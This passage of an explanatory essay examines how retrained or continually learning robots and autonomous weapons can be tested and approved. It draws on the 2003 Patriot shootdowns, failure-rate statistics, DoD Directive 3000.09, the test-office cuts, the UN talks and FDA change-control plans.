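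If engineers retrain the software on forest data, it may behave differently even in the buildings where it passed its tests. They need to test it in the forest and repeat the earlier tests in the buildings to check that nothing has broken, which is called regression testing. A removable adapter makes this easier, because the original software keeps its approval and only the version with the adapter needs new approval.

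Software that keeps learning in use is the hardest to approve. Two robots deployed with identical software may behave differently after a week in different places, and nobody will have tested either new version. Before deployment, testers can only approve the learning process and limit what it may change.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Software can fail in unfamiliar conditions even if it hasn't learned or changed. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. All three airmen on board died. In both cases, Patriot had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile.

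The British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found several causes. Patriot's classification rules covered missiles from all over the world and were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed. The battery's crew were still waiting for communications equipment, so they lacked the wider picture of air traffic. Their training had focused more on generic threats than on spotting false alarms.

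The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. Patriot's operating procedures suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, it engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so almost everything in the sky was friendly. Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the chance of a fatal mistake were one in a million per observation, three million observations would produce three fatal mistakes on average.

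More testing alone might not have saved the airmen. The Defense Science Board also noted that the identification equipment had performed poorly in many training exercises, and nobody had properly fixed it.

### How many test runs it takes

Ruling out rare failures takes a great deal of testing. If a robot fails in a share p of its runs and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

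(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The eight hours of practice planned for TIAMAT's second phase would allow 48 ten-minute runs if the team needed no time between them. If none of those runs failed, the upper limit on the robot's failure rate would be about 6%, at 95% confidence. A robot that fails in 2% of its runs would have a 38% chance of completing all 48 without a failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed, with no failures | Time at ten minutes per run |
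|---|---|---|
| About 6% | 48 | 8 hours |
| 1% | About 300 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 5,000 hours |

If one run fails, the number of runs required rises from 3,000 to about 4,700. The robot also has to be much better than the requirement to have a good chance of passing. A robot that fails in exactly 1 of every 1,000 runs has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure, and even one that fails in 1 of every 10,000 has a 26% chance of failing at least once.

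The runs are rarely independent. Suppose the team makes eight runs at each of six sites, and runs at the same site tend to succeed or fail together. A common correction for such groups is:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

m is the number of runs per site and ρ is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.5, the 48 runs are worth about 11 independent ones, and the limit rises from 6% to about 25%. Under time pressure, a team therefore learns more from a few runs at many sites than from many runs at one.

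Repeated retraining can also make a test less reliable, because each new version gets another chance to pass by luck. Suppose engineers produce ten versions overnight, each with a true failure rate of 5% per run, and test them until one completes 48 runs without a failure. Each version has an 8.5% chance of passing. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 59%. The team needs to run fresh tests on the version it chooses or set a stricter passing standard that accounts for the number of attempts.

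If software learns after every run, each version gets at most one trial, and one success shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 95%. Testers can instead treat a whole period of learning as one trial, in which they start the robot from the approved version, let it learn for eight hours, and then check whether it still behaves safely. Running 48 of these trials would take 384 hours of learning, plus the checks. Even if the robot passed every trial, the results would again rule out only failure rates above about 6%.

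### Counting simulations and earlier tests

No unit can run 3,000 physical tests overnight, so it has to rely partly on simulation and on tests from before the change. Simulated runs help only with failures that the simulator can reproduce. The total failure rate has two parts:

p = p_m + p_u

p_m is the rate of failures that the simulator models and p_u the rate of those it doesn't. If 100,000 simulated runs produce no failures and the simulator gets the rates right, p_m is below about 0.003%. But if it has no sticky clay, those runs give no information about falls on sticky clay. Only the 48 physical runs do, provided that some of them took place on clay, and their limit is still about 6%.

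The simulator may also get the rate of the modelled failures wrong. If engineers assume that these failures are at most ten times as common in reality as in simulation, the limit on p_m rises to 0.03%, which is still useful. However, they can only check that assumption by comparing simulated failures with physical ones, and a good robot fails very rarely.

Simulation helps more with results that vary from run to run, such as average walking speed. Engineers can run the robot over the same routes in the simulator and outdoors, then use the differences to correct the simulator's average over thousands of other routes. If simulated and real speeds correlate at 0.8, this correction can cut the number of physical runs needed for a given precision by up to 64%.

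Earlier physical tests raise a similar problem. Suppose the search robot completed 3,000 runs in buildings without a failure and has since completed 48 in the forest. Engineers could count each old run as a fraction a of a new one:

n_total = n_new + a·n_old

| Weight of each building run | Equivalent forest runs | Upper limit on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 348 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 1,548 | 0.2% |
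| 1 | 3,048 | 0.1% |

The choice of weight changes the result by a factor of about 60, and the 48 forest runs provide little evidence about which weight is right. A measured transfer distance between the buildings and the forest could inform the choice, but there is no established way to convert that distance into a weight. A unit that badly needs the robot will be tempted to choose a high weight.

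Deciding separately for each part of the system how much old tests count is more defensible. If retraining changed only the person detector, earlier tests of the emergency stop's electronics can probably count in full, as long as the stop doesn't use the detector's output. But if the system will now operate on wet leaves, tests of its stopping distance on concrete can't count in full, even if the software is identical.

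### What US rules require after a change

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) has detailed rules on testing adapted military systems. It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but exempts unarmed platforms, so it wouldn't cover the search robot.

Under the directive, the armed services must test changes made after a weapon's initial operational testing to make sure they haven't degraded critical safety features, a practice known as regression testing. Testers should use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. They must also identify any new operating states, such as a new mode of movement, and the Pentagon's test office can require additional tests of each one. If the rules for switching between states change, the whole system may need new operational tests.

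The services must also watch for changes in the environment that call for more testing, even when the software stays the same. This can prevent unchanged software from keeping its approval without that testing, but only if somebody notices the change.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before the forces use them. A modified version needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved and so fall outside the approval's scope. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

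| Change | What the directive requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged software in a new place | Monitoring for changes that need more tests, and a new senior review if the environment is substantially different | How large a difference is substantial |
| Retrained software | Tests of critical safety features and of new operating states, and a new senior review if the algorithms are substantially different | Whether new weights in the same network count as a different algorithm |
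| Software that keeps learning | The same rules as for other changes | How to test changes that happen during a mission |

Several kinds of weapon don't need the senior review, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks by missiles or other equipment. A system much like Patriot might therefore avoid the review, but it would still need testing. Given the shootdowns, this exemption seems to deserve more scrutiny than its defensive purpose implies.

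Before senior officials approve a weapon for use, the directive also requires tests showing that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. However, the directive sets no minimum number of trials, maximum failure rate or time limit for retesting.

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive as an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons, but acknowledged that it showed the Pentagon was serious about having policies and processes in this area.

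These rules may already have changed. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the department has issued the update. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the secretary must notify Congress's defence committees of any change within 30 days. Congress has also passed a provision on notification of waivers under the directive, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

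*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that the definition of an autonomous weapon include the software that processes sensor data and makes decisions, as well as the drone or munition. Retraining that software would then more clearly count as modifying a weapon.

### A smaller test office

The rules rely heavily on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent test office. The office decides what additional tests a changed weapon needs and sets standards for collecting data once the weapon is in service.

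In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office cut from 94 staff to 46, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects in June 2026. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the number of programmes the test office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in one year, after several years between 237 and 266. By February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 projects on one of the Pentagon's faster routes for developing weapons. The office's staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, often outside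 their fields.

Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing. GAO found a risk that faults would go undetected, but it did not confirm a case in a weapon that troops had received. Still, if units start retraining systems every few days, the office will have many more changes to judge with fewer people.

Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's testing office removed its annual reports from public view. A defence official said adversaries could use AI to find US weaknesses in the reports. That concern is reasonable, but without the reports, outside researchers can't check how well weapons performed after a change.

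### The case for faster approval

Advocates of faster approval argue that delay is dangerous too. If an enemy changes tactics every few days and approving an update takes months, soldiers will be using software its developers know is out of date. The Ukrainian volunteers who retrained a reconnaissance model after Russian forces changed their camouflage could hardly have waited months. Hegseth summarised his approach in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

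A comparison supports part of this argument. Suppose the search robot's old software fails in 12 of 48 forest runs and the retrained software fails in none. The retrained software is almost certainly better in that forest, even though 48 runs can't show that it fails less than once in 1,000. If the unit has to send a robot the next morning, using the old, approved version would be riskier. But 48 runs may not reveal a rare, serious fault that retraining introduced, and the unit may not have to send a robot at all.

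ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo, signed on 28 September 2026, in which Hegseth applied similar reasoning to defences against drones. Under the memo, commanders should weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using a system, and they can get interim approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. Officials must use relevant earlier approvals and test results from other parts of the department to speed up their decisions.

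According to the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk". This rule is sensible for identical equipment at a similar base. It is harder to apply to retrained software, because the services may need new tests to find out whether there is a new risk.

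A separate Pentagon instruction on software took effect on 8 September 2026. It links operational evaluation to the automated pipelines that deliver updates, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. Such a pipeline could let a unit run thousands of simulated regression tests on a retrained model within hours. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* adds that teams using AI to write or test software must record the models, versions and important datasets they used. Similar records for retrained robot policies would let investigators identify which version a robot was running when it failed.

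### Legal review and the UN talks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review new weapons before they use them. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state carries out its own reviews and doesn't have to publish them.

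Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions doesn't state when a modified weapon becomes a new one. A 2006 guide by the International Committee of the Red Cross recommends reviewing weapons again after modification. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews when the armed services acquire or modify autonomous weapons.

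A legal review depends partly on technical tests. Lawyers can't judge whether a weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians in a city if it has been tested only in a desert. Retraining may make test results out of date, and continued learning may do so repeatedly. If the review requirement were interpreted strictly, every update would need a new review, which would be impossible for a robot that learns every hour, but a loose interpretation would allow a long series of small changes without any review.

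In its 2021 position, the ICRC called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A weapon that kept learning after its last test would probably be hard to reconcile with that standard, but one retrained and retested between missions might meet it. The ICRC repeated its call for a treaty after the UN talks in November 2026. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that the ICRC wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict all others.

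The talks took place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. At a review conference that ended on 21 November, the members agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. A group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

This was less than many governments wanted. Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that Brazil and six other countries had proposed negotiations on binding rules, and that campaigners called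 the result watered down. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement that kept a binding agreement possible.

States still decide for themselves when an adapted weapon needs another review. The new instrument could set a common rule, for example by requiring a review whenever a weapon learns from new data or is used outside the conditions it was tested in. The public accounts of the November agreement don't mention such a rule.

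### Approving changes in advance

Regulators could approve certain changes in advance, rather than approving every update from scratch or letting units change whatever they like. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already does this for medical software. Congress gave it explicit authority in 2022, and it issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, a company planning to retrain its scan-reading software for a new brand of scanner would specify the training data, a separate set of test scans and the minimum accuracy. If the FDA approves the plan and the update passes the tests, the company can release it without another application. A change that the plan doesn't cover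 may need a new application, and the plan can't be used to give the software a different medical purpose.

The guidance also allows for changes that differ between places, such as software that adapts to one hospital's patients, which resembles a search robot adapting to one forest. A plan for the robot might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Example for the search robot |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Engineers may retrain the forest adapter but not the emergency stop or the runtime monitor |
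| Operating envelope | Slopes up to 20 degrees, loads up to 5 kg, no streams or cliff edges |
| Regression tests | All earlier building scenarios in simulation, and a physical sample chosen at random |
| New tests | 48 physical runs across at least 12 forest sites |
| Pass mark | No unsafe contact with people, no falls that damage the robot, and no loss of emergency stops |
| If the update fails | Restore the last approved version and keep the robot out of the forest |

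The 48 runs still rule out only failure rates above about 6%, or a higher figure if runs at the same site tend to succeed or fail together. The plan therefore has to reduce the harm a failure could do, for instance by making the robot move slowly and keep away from people at first. The unit could relax these limits as further runs add evidence. The limits resemble the pre-approved ones that West and colleagues propose for local support teams.

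An operating envelope works only if someone can tell when the robot leaves it. A tilt sensor can measure a 20-degree slope, but wet clay may look like firm soil until a foot slips. Runtime monitors can help, although they give more false alarms and miss more failures in unfamiliar places. For conditions the robot can't measure, its operators may have to mark the boundary on a map before the mission.

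The medical comparison also has limits. An enemy may study a robot's envelope and wait just outside it, whereas patients don't change to defeat a scan reader. The FDA is independent of the companies it regulates, while a defence ministry often buys, tests, approves and uses the same system. An independent test office partly makes up for this lack of independence if it has enough staff to check the plans and examine the results.

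For software that keeps learning, the plan should require each update to be compared with the approved version. If the robot's usual foot height may rise by up to 1 cm a night, it could be 30 cm higher after a month without any update breaking the rule. A limit of 5 cm from the approved height would prevent this. It wouldn't catch every harmful combination of small changes, so the unit would still need to bring the robot back regularly for regression testing.
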